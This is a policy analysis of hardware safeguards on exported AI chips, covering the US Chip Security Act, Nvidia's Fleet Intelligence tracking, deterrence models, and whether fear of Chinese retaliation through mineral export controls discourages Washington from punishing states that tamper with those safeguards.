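# Retaliation by states punished over AI chips, and whether fear of it prevents punishment

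## From detected tampering to a penalty on a state

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The United States controls their export, above all to China, and Congress is close to requiring that advanced chips sold abroad carry safeguards that report the chips' location. A chip with such safeguards is a governed AI chip, and tampering means disabling, altering or bypassing the safeguards. A state caught tampering could face a penalty against itself or its firms, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supply. It could then retaliate by withholding minerals, punishing foreign companies, pressuring American allies or threatening Taiwan. A government that expects retaliation may decide that the penalty is not worth imposing, and a state that foresees this has less reason to leave the safeguards alone.

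No government has yet punished a state for tampering with governed chips. The evidence on whether fear of retaliation prevents punishment therefore comes from related disputes, in which states retaliated in kind against sanctions or chip controls.

### The chips and why states restrict them

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of them in one data centre and a great deal of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a government that wants some control over AI would start with this hardware. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and computing power is easy to measure. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A few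 firms also dominate the main production steps, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography that prints the finest patterns onto silicon.

American lawmakers have a narrower reason. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up chip tracking in March 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, wanted assurance that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

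The legal tool is the export control, a rule that requires a licence to send a good abroad or to a given user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls and has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. BIS licenses the sale but sees much less of what happens afterwards. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls rely on checking who uses a chip after the sale and detecting its diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, how smugglers exploit this. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and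 disappears. Some shipments reach 10,000 GPUs.

### What the safeguards report

Safeguards on chips are meant to supply the missing information, and the simplest kind reports location. In the method Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Signals take time to travel, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The identity is needed because a quick reply from another chip would not show where this one is.

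Another check looks for signs of interference. Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, sells a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which it says includes a processor inventory, alerts and integrity checks. The integrity check compares a processor's state with a reference record of what that state should be. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a small program on the customer's servers collects the readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is read-only, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reports Nvidia's statement that the service has no "kill switch", so it can only raise an alarm.

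Ansari surveys 20 hardware mechanisms, from billing records that cloud firms already keep to speculative devices that would enforce limits inside the chip. Those most useful for checking a treaty between states are also the least mature. On-chip meters that count computation, for instance, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Ansari proposes that governed hardware be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. It would not have to withstand every attack by a state. How useful such a seal is depends on the consequences of breaking it.

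### Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, certain cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing, known as neoclouds, will have to use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they hold and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that figure doesn't show how many diversions it would catch. The announcement came in the week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced Congress over chips that had ended up in China. Nvidia gave no starting date or audit method, as TecnoAndroid notes, and it disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's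 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had "been subjected to tampering or an attempt at tampering". The department could verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a register of them.

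In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's November announcement makes the association's claim harder to defend, at least for location tracking.

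As of early December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century. Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes to the measure, which she says would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad.

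The 2025 text contains no penalty on a state. It defines tampering broadly but requires only that tampering be reported to a Commerce official. No international agreement sets such a penalty either. An article in War on the Rocks, a journal of strategy and defence, sketches an AI agreement whose parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be, but no states have signed such an agreement for governed chips.

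### The steps between an alarm and a penalty

Without a fixed penalty, each detected breach has to pass through a series of separate decisions, and different people take them.

Under the Act, the first sign of tampering would come from an exporter, though it could also come from an audit or an informant. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate and awaits the House, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their evidence brings in and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Much can go wrong before any official decides anything. A chip that stops reporting may only have lost its connection, and an exporter with sales at stake may judge its information too weak to report. BIS, which Transformer describes as extremely short of resources, may be slow to get to a report.

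BIS and, in criminal cases, the Justice Department then have to find the people and firms responsible for the breach, and attribution has so far gone no further. In November 2025 prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals over a smuggling scheme. In March 2026, in a separate case, they indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. Both cases concern smuggling, which doesn't necessarily involve tampering with a chip's safeguards, and neither has a government as a defendant. Prosecutors can win such cases without showing whether anyone in Beijing knew. Accusing a state would require evidence that its officials knew, which would have to come from intelligence agencies, and they may not want to reveal how they got it.

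If officials do name a state, the decision passes to political leaders. The Commerce Department can block chip exports without consulting Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, but it does not act alone on matters this important. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, directed the department to issue its November 2026 rule on Chinese firms' access to chip clusters. A case against a state would involve the same offices, which would weigh the breach alongside trade talks, financial markets and military plans. This is the easiest place for a government to stop. It can ask for better evidence, protest in private or save the accusation for a negotiation, and nothing in the Act as introduced would force it to publish its finding.

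A government that goes ahead still chooses the penalty and the target. It can fine a trading company, refuse licences to a whole country or cut a bank off from the dollar system. The lighter options let it claim to have acted while barely affecting the state itself. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, which would build part of the penalty into the hardware.

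The punished state may comply, deny everything, find other suppliers or retaliate. If it retaliates, the government that imposed the penalty must decide whether to keep it or bargain it away. Officials can foresee that choice while they are still deciding whether to impose the penalty, so the prospect of retaliation can stop a penalty before it is announced.

### Iklé's question

Arms-control specialists faced this problem long before AI chips. Around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, public debate focused on whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought what happened after detection mattered more. In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that violators fear detection only if they expect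 the consequences to outweigh their gains. Iklé (1961) repeated the argument in *After Detection – What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* the following January.

In symbols, let *G* be the violator's gain, *p* the chance of detection, *q* the chance that the injured side responds once it knows, and *C* the cost of that response to the violator. Deterrence then needs

*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

Better sensors raise *p*, but even certain detection (*p* = 1) deters nobody if *q* is close to zero. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes Iklé's statement that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Circumventing or absorbing a penalty lowers *C*. Discouraging it lowers *q*, as a credible threat of retaliation does.

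Iklé was pessimistic about most responses. He expected the pressure of world opinion to fade because memories are short, and sanctions to hurt cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that the injured country would keep sanctions up, since it might value other long-term policies more than answering one evasion. Merely restoring the earlier military balance would deter little, because a violator would keep its gains if undetected and at worst end up where it began. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". Effective deterrence needed punishment that went further, and the punisher had to show beforehand that it would bear the expense and the risk of a sharper arms race.

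The same distinction applies to chips. Refusing the next shipment to a state that tampered with the last one is close to restoration, because the state keeps the results of any computing it has already done. A penalty that left it worse off than an honest buyer would have to go further, giving it more reason to retaliate. The analogy is weaker because Iklé had in mind parties to a treaty, while the rules on AI chips are American law, and a state that never accepted them can call a penalty illegitimate.

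Forty years later, Roberts found this pessimism partly out of date. By then treaties had inspectorates and procedures for handling breaches, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But Roberts also saw that states seldom help punish a breach that does not endanger them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

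### Disputed evidence, blamed firms and secret breaches

Most disputes that can serve as analogies for a tampering case began with a public act. No one had to prove that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Washington published the rules when it tightened its chip controls. A dispute over tampering would instead start with a technical reading that one company collected and one government interpreted.

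Others could dispute that reading. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons but failed to persuade many allies. He adds that allies can find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it, which makes doubt useful to a government that fears retaliation. Publishing more proof might settle the argument, but it would show the violator how the safeguard caught it.

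The accused state can also blame a firm. Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the informant bill, says that "China continues to smuggle these chips", and his office counts at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each, but the criminal charges name individuals. Beijing could deny involvement, promise an inquiry or even jail a trader. Washington would then have to either accept the story or punish a state on evidence it may not be able to show. Washington may also prefer to blame a firm, because prosecuting a middleman is far less damaging to it than sanctioning a country and still produces a conviction.

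Secrecy has the largest effect on what outsiders can learn. If Washington found interference through a confidential audit and let it pass, no one else would know there had been anything to punish. The president would also avoid the domestic political damage of backing down in public. Public disputes are the ones in which officials chose to act or could not hide their inaction, so they probably make penalties look more likely than they would be for tampering that only a few officials knew about.

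## Why the threat of retaliation can stop a penalty

A threat to retaliate has little force unless the state making it controls something that others need and cannot quickly get elsewhere. Even the largest trading nations have this control over only a few goods and services, because most have many sellers.

### Hubs in the world economy

Liberal theorists saw globalisation as a network with many paths between any two points, which no single state could dominate. Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponised interdependence* that many economic networks have instead grown around a few hubs. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Leaving then makes sense only if many others leave too. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, was founded by banks that only wanted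 something faster and safer than telegrams. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call the use of either power against other countries weaponized interdependence. It requires laws and agencies that can give the orders, as well as a well-placed hub. Through SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States gathered enormous amounts of data but had no institutions that could make American e-commerce firms cut other countries off.

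Governed AI chips would give Washington some power to monitor chips abroad and some power to cut off supply. The chips' location reports would go to an American company or agency, much as bank messages pass through SWIFT, and the threat to refuse further chips depends on a chokepoint in the supply chain.

Farrell and Newman expected some targets of such coercion to withdraw from the networks, and others to try to turn the networks against the stronger state or rebuild them to reduce their own exposure. China had already begun to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018.

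By 2025 the United States had itself become a target of economic coercion. *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay by Farrell and Newman in *Foreign Affairs*, dated the change to that June, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China. It argued that Americans were learning how it felt to have others do to them what they had done to others for two decades. When China extended its mineral controls in October, Farrell argued in his newsletter that Beijing was deliberately copying the American rules that claim authority over chips made abroad. China was also asking licence applicants for detailed company information, which gave it a way to monitor companies as well as cut off their supplies. Farrell expected the offices running the controls to survive even if China withdrew the rules, making it easier to retaliate again.

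### Chips against minerals

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three tests for a real chokepoint. One country or a close alliance must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and cutting them off must hurt them far more than it hurts the seller. Nvidia passes the first test with more than 85 per cent of the AI chip market, as does China with about 90 per cent of the refining of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars and weapons. American tariffs fail it because the United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports. Medical masks failed the second test. In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

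Control of a chokepoint gives a state counter-leverage. A state is in a stronger position if it has escalation dominance, which means it can raise the stakes at each stage of a dispute and suffer less than its opponent. According to War on the Rocks, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn introduced the term alongside his picture of conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs. The RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) describes the ideal as being able to win at every rung and to choose the rung on which the dispute is settled. In a dispute over chips, the lower rungs might be fines on traders and refused licences, and the higher ones a mineral embargo or a ban on dollar payments. A government that expects to lose on the higher rungs has reason not to impose even the mildest penalty.

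Cutting off a state's minerals hurts it sooner than cutting off its AI chips. American manufacturers ran short of magnets within weeks of China's export controls in April 2025. A state that loses its supply of AI chips can keep using the ones it has, and its loss grows only as rivals install newer chips. Stockpiles can narrow this gap by delaying mineral shortages. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, notes that American defence stockpiles would sustain some military production for several months, and that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets.

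Minerals are probably easier to replace than advanced chips, though replacing them could take years. Fishman says a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to bring into production, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that the United States could break China's hold in two. Camba notes that Western firms developed the main refining methods decades ago and could use them again. He expects new plants in allied countries to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they open as planned. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer because they are hard to separate and almost all the processing is in China. Camba estimates that American and allied firms control about 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment. Smuggling makes up only part of China's shortfall in chips. He cites a median estimate that 140,000 advanced processors reached China illegally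 in 2024, or 6 to 10 per cent of its AI computing capacity.

Mineral restrictions and chip controls both lose force with use, and analysts disagree about which weakens faster. When China used rare earths to pressure Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by funding new suppliers. Camba concludes that mineral pressure weakens itself, whereas chip controls regain force because each generation of American chips leaves China behind again. He also argues that Chinese purchases of weaker American chips help fund the next generation, but this depends on China continuing to buy, and he reports that Beijing has signalled limits on the purchases. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Downward Spiral in U.S.-China Trade Be Stopped* argues the opposite, that China's own chips, though less efficient and more expensive than Nvidia's, have already made an American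 ban easier to bear.

Tolerance for economic pain may matter more than any of this. Fishman believes Washington holds the stronger chokepoints, including the dollar and jet engines, but the White House, in his view, retreats as soon as markets fall. The ZTE case shows how much damage American pressure can do when it lasts. The company stopped its main operations within weeks and survived only because Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump for a reprieve.

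Each side, or others on its behalf, has claimed escalation dominance. American Affairs explains that Trump believed a country selling more to the United States than it buys has more to lose from tariffs. The economist Adam Posen, quoted by Foreign Affairs, thought China held the advantage, and an article carried by WITA, the Washington International Trade Association, took the tariff contest of April and May 2025 as proof that China could bear the pain longer. By May 2026, Al Majalla's *There’s no need to fear China’s economy* suggested that American officials might privately concede the point, at least "for now". Camba's forecast is compatible with that view. Leverage from chips may well be stronger over ten years, but an official deciding on a penalty has to get through the first few months. As Camba acknowledges, China's threat was enough in 2025 to make Washington pause a major export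 rule.

### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how these pressures could affect a decision. Its numbers are an illustration and come from no real dispute. Let *B* be the benefit of punishing a breach, including any deterrence of later ones. Let *C* be what the penalty costs the punishing state directly, for example in lost chip sales, *p* the chance of retaliation and *R* the damage retaliation would do. (In the inequality for Iklé's argument, *p* and *C* stood for the chance of detection and the violator's cost.) The state punishes if

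*B* > *C* + *pR*.

Suppose that punishing has a benefit *B* of 10 and a cost *C* of 3, and that retaliation would do damage *R* of 20. Punishing is worthwhile only if 20*p* is less than 7, so the probability of retaliation, *p*, must be below 0.35. At a 40 per cent chance of retaliation, the expected cost is 3 + 8 = 11, which is more than the benefit, so the government does not punish even though it thinks retaliation is less likely than not. Threats can therefore work without being very believable, provided that the damage would be large.

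In the model, a government is also more willing to punish when *R* is smaller. If stockpiles halved *R* to 10, the limit on *p* would rise to 0.7, and if *R* fell below 7, the government would punish even if it were certain of retaliation. A rise in its own costs would make it less willing. If chipmakers stood to lose a bigger market and *C* doubled to 6, the limit would drop to 0.2.

Officials can also look for a lighter penalty. Fining a smuggling company might bring a benefit of only 2 at a cost of 0.5, with a 5 per cent chance of the same retaliation. The expected cost, including the risk of retaliation, is 1.5, so the fine is worth imposing even though the heavier penalty is not.

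Using a single number for each cost leaves out who bears it. A mineral embargo would quickly hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers that have lobbyists and employees in many congressional districts. Much of the benefit of punishing would come later, as prevented tampering, which no company would notice. A president worried about the next election might therefore treat *B* as smaller than it is.

The government might also plan to drop the penalty if retaliation began, which would limit the damage to 4 but preserve only 2 of the benefit. It would then gain 7 without retaliation and lose 5 with it, so punishing would be worthwhile if the probability of retaliation, *p*, were below about 0.58. The option to retreat makes the government more willing to punish, but a target that expects a retreat has more reason to retaliate, which raises *p*.

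### The violator's calculation

A state considering tampering has to guess whether it would be punished. Suppose a penalty would cause it a loss of *L*, and it expects a 0.9 chance of being detected and a 0.8 chance of being punished if detected. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × *L*, or 0.72*L*. If it would gain 0.3*L* from tampering, it does better to leave the safeguards alone.

Now suppose the violator's threats cut the chance of punishment to 0.2. Its expected loss falls to 0.18*L*, and the same tampering leaves it 0.12*L* ahead. Even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 0.2*L*, which is still less than the gain. With a 0.9 chance of detection, the chance of punishment would have to be above one in three to deter this violator.

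Washington could try a heavier penalty instead. Doubling it would raise the expected loss to 0.36*L*, enough to deter tampering if the chance of punishment stayed at 0.2. But that chance might fall, since a harsher penalty does more harm to the punisher and gives the target more reason to retaliate. At 0.15, the expected loss would be 0.27*L* and tampering would be worthwhile again.

### When the threat is a bluff

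A punished state also loses by retaliating, so its threat may be empty. Fishman compares the roughly $3.4 billion China earned from rare-earth exports in 2024 with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 per cent of America's neodymium, a single rare earth, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. But the $3.4 billion counts only lost sales. Camba adds that Chinese manufacturers buy the same metals, and that the benchmark price inside China of one widely used rare-earth oxide rose by about 40 per cent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. China also permanently loses customers that build their own refineries. Even with those losses added, an embargo would probably cost China far less than its targets, which makes the threat easier to believe.

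The American economist Thomas Schelling analyzed such threats for the nuclear age in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). People make threats to change what someone else does, and if a threat fails, they may well prefer not to carry it out. The other side knows this, so whoever makes a threat has to make it hard to back down, for instance by staking their reputation in public, or the threat won't be believed. They can also start a process that neither side fully controls, so that the danger is real even if no one would choose the worst outcome. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

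China's threat to restrict minerals is easier to believe because Beijing can carry it out gradually. Officials can delay a few export licences, see what happens and then delay more. An attack on Taiwan would do China far more harm, and a threat to launch one over lost chip supplies would be hard to believe. The threat could still frighten Washington if a blockade or military exercise might escalate.

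Whether a target gains from retaliating also depends on the punisher's record of backing down. If a penalty does the target 20 units of harm and retaliating would do it another 5, retaliation is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting the penalty lifted is better than one in four. Each retreat by Washington raises the target's estimate of that chance. Fishman argues that the past year has given Chinese leaders reason to doubt that the United States would sustain an economic fight, and a state planning to tamper would look at the same record.

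Schelling's reasoning applies to the American threat too. A threat works only if the other side believes that compliance will spare it. If Beijing expects to lose access to American chips whatever it does, it gains nothing by respecting the safeguards. Fishman distinguishes weakening a rival, which calls for using economic leverage now, from deterring one, which calls for building up the rival's dependence and holding the leverage in reserve. A government that bans most chip sales to slow China's progress has therefore already imposed much of the penalty it could have threatened for tampering.

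Either side can also misread the other's moves. *Dangerous Thresholds* reports that in 1995 NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the strike as a major escalation. A licensing change that Washington considers routine enforcement could likewise look like a major escalation to Beijing. In October 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, denied that China's mineral rules were proportional retaliation and called them economic coercion. If governments disagree about what counts as a proportionate response, neither can estimate *p* or *R* with much confidence.

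### Rivals that expect more disputes

Some targets resist sanctions even when giving in would hurt them less. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that this happens when a government expects many more disputes with the same opponent. It worries that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute, by transferring resources and by giving it a reputation for yielding, and it will put up with heavy losses to avoid this. A state imposing sanctions on a likely future enemy will also accept losses of its own as long as the enemy loses more. Close allies worry less about future disputes and concede more readily, but states are reluctant to sanction them. The paradox is that states use sanctions most readily against the opponents least likely to give in.

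In the model, a long rivalry both encourages and discourages punishment. It raises *B*, because harming the rival becomes a benefit in itself, and it raises *p*, because the target wants to show that it does not yield. Suppose that *B* rises from 10 to 14 while *C* and *R* stay at 3 and 20. The state will now punish at any *p* below 0.55, up from 0.35. But if the rivalry has also raised the chance of retaliation from 0.3 to 0.6, the state will not impose a penalty that it would have imposed on a friendlier country.

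China's behaviour in 2025 fits Drezner's account of targets. According to *China's Long Economic War* (2025), China's responses to trade pressure continually surprised hawks in Washington. The European Union, by contrast, accepted higher American tariffs that year and lowered some of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* reports that the EU attributes this to its dependence on the United States for security. Drezner would expect an ally to concede more, but Europe also had no way to apply pressure as quickly as China could with rare earths, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from expectations and how much from bargaining power.

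### Does mutual dependence restrain both sides?

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who shaped the liberal view, see more balance in these networks. In Farrell and Newman's summary, they argue that global networks have several hubs, that the spokes connect to one another over time, and that most dependence runs both ways. Nye later argued that "entanglement" discourages cyberattacks, because an attacker would damage systems it also relies on. This reasoning suggests that neither government would push a dispute over chips and minerals very far, because China needs foreign customers and technology, and American factories need Chinese metals.

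Some evidence supports this. Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and Trump claimed that the United States needed nothing from Canada. Yet he exempted most Canadian goods from his 25 per cent tariff. By December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 per cent, according to Fishman, who cites an estimate that the full tariff would have cost American households about $700 each. China did not use its American government bonds as a weapon in the 2025 dispute, which the Council on Foreign Relations takes as a sign that finance is hard to turn into leverage. China's decision also fits Nye's argument, since a large sale would have cut the value of the bonds it still held.

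Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is evidence against the idea that mutual dependence restrains states. Analysts had assumed that Tehran would never close the strait because its own oil leaves that way. According to Fishman, Iran instead hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, which scared off tankers carrying its neighbours' oil while its own kept sailing. Energy prices soared, and Washington eased sanctions on Russian oil and on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil. Dependence had looked mutual, but Iran found a way to make the other side bear most of the harm. Fishman concludes that states, when they have a choice, use one-sided dependence as a weapon rather than mutual dependence.

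Restraint also depends on each side judging its position correctly. In a blog post quoted by Econlib, Kyle Chan argues that neither the United States nor China has escalation dominance, though both believe they do. If both governments expect to win, they can escalate several times before either learns it was wrong.

Even if Keohane and Nye are right, mutual restraint would not necessarily protect the safeguards on chips. Dependence lowers *p*, because the target has something to lose by retaliating, but it also raises *C* and *R* for the state that would punish. The violator has already acted by the time the punisher faces these costs, so if both sides then hold back, they avoid a conflict but the tampering goes unpunished. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its chip controls to the foreign affiliates of restricted firms, and China answered ten days later with new mineral licences.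 At Busan both agreed to suspend their measures for a year. The exchange was less even than it looked, because the United States gave up its original rule while China gave up only a reply it had just announced.

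## China's mineral export controls as an answer to US chip controls, 2023–2025

In October 2025, China restricted mineral exports in response to limits on chips for the fourth time in a little over two years. Between the first and fourth times, it also restricted them twice in response to American tariffs. Its retaliation became faster and more damaging over that period, and only the later rounds changed American policy.

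### Six Chinese steps and what came before them

China had no comprehensive export-control law until December 2020. *Security Holism* (Combs 2025), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists China's later mineral controls alongside the foreign actions that preceded them. The dates in the first five rows below come from its timeline.

| Move by the US or an ally | Chinese step | Gap |
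|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands restricts exports of chipmaking equipment | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days |
| 17 October 2023: the US tightens its rules on AI chips | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: the US restricts 24 chipmaking tools | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 1 day |
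| 1 February 2025: the US adds a 10 per cent tariff | 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | 3 days |
| 2 April 2025: the US announces global tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: the US extends its controls to affiliates of listed firms | 9 October 2025: five more rare earths, plus rules on foreign-made goods | 10 days |

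The gap in the first row is misleading because China's main grievance in July 2023 was the American chip controls of October 2022. Those controls were almost nine months old, and Japan and the Netherlands had since joined them. Combs attributes the early delays to a new legal framework and inexperienced customs enforcement. He thinks that by 2025 officials probably had measures ready and were waiting for an occasion to use them.

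Gallium and germanium were a pointed choice, because chipmakers use both. Requiring a licence let Beijing refuse any shipment, though it did not stop the trade. The target of the graphite controls is less certain. They came three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, but also 16 days after the European Union opened an investigation into Chinese electric cars, whose batteries need graphite.

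In December 2024 Beijing went from licensing to a ban. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it would not, in principle, permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). At a press conference that day, the ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. The ban also covered resale from third countries. According to the German law firm GvW (2025), European companies could no longer pass Chinese gallium or germanium on to any American customer, or supply the US military with any Chinese dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses).

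Some Chinese controls had other purposes. In December 2023 Beijing banned exports of rare-earth processing technology, which Combs interprets as protecting China's own industry. Others were warnings, such as the licensing requirement for antimony exports in September 2024. In January 2025 Beijing also publicly reminded President-elect Trump that it could impose more mineral controls. Neither warning prevented further US measures. The Biden administration restricted chipmaking tools less than three months after the antimony rule, and Trump raised tariffs about two weeks after the reminder.

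### Answers to chip controls and answers to tariffs

China imposed the controls of February and April 2025 in response to US tariffs. Combs explains that Beijing first matched the American rates exactly, but equal tariffs hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys. Beijing compensated by requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It chose these rare earths more for their importance to defence and aerospace than to general industry.

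The mineral export controls that China imposed in response to tariffs soon affected bargaining over chips. *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), a commentary by Xing Jiaying and Xinyue Hu for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that talks in London in 2025 produced a framework on both rare earths and chip controls. Around the same time, Washington relaxed some restrictions on sales of AI chips to China. The timing doesn't prove that minerals won the concession, since the US government also had money to gain. The Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* points out that Washington let Nvidia sell its downgraded H20 chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

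The October package was harder to classify. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a MOFCOM spokesman linked it both to the American affiliates rule and to the diversion of Chinese minerals. The newsletter Geopolitechs lists other irritants from the preceding weeks, including three rounds of additions to the American blacklist of foreign firms and new port fees on Chinese ships. RSIS points to American lawmakers' calls for wider controls on chipmaking equipment. Ma's *China's rare earth controls can 'forbid any country on Earth from participating'* (2025) quotes the economist Robin Brooks, who thought tariffs were still the real cause because they had cut Chinese exporters' profits so badly that Beijing had to escalate.

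Chips were probably the trigger, but Beijing could hardly have written such elaborate rules in ten days that included a national holiday. The rules rest legally on regulations from October 2024. Egmont also suggests that Beijing wanted to keep Chinese manufacturers from moving production abroad, a motive unrelated to any American measure. If so, a different dispute might have set off much the same package, and the United States could not have been sure of avoiding it by holding back on chips.

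### How the October 2025 rules worked

In several announcements on 9 October, Beijing extended licensing to five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), to equipment for mining and refining rare earths, and to superhard materials and advanced batteries. One announcement covered technical knowledge and barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) alarmed foreign governments most. It applied to companies outside China selling to customers outside China.

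Under the notice, a foreign company needed a Chinese licence to export any of three groups of goods:

- Magnets, parts and certain chipmaking materials produced abroad, if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value.
- Listed goods produced abroad from Chinese rare earths with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology.
- Listed goods that originally came from China.

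The third group came under control at once, and the other two were to follow on 1 December. A motor assembly worth $10,000 would have needed a licence if it held $10 worth of listed Chinese rare earths. Each seller had to give the next buyer a form stating the percentage and the duty to apply to MOFCOM before re-exporting the goods. According to the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, "foreign" in the notice meant anywhere outside mainland China, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

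MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for military users, for weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, and for firms on its control lists and subsidiaries in which those firms held 50 per cent or more. It would decide case by case on licences for developing or making logic chips (processors) at 14 nanometres or below, where smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and memory chips with 256 or more layers of storage cells. Case-by-case review also covered the equipment and materials for making such chips, and research on AI with potential military uses. Case-by-case review gave officials more room to bargain than a ban would, because they could approve one chipmaker and keep another waiting.

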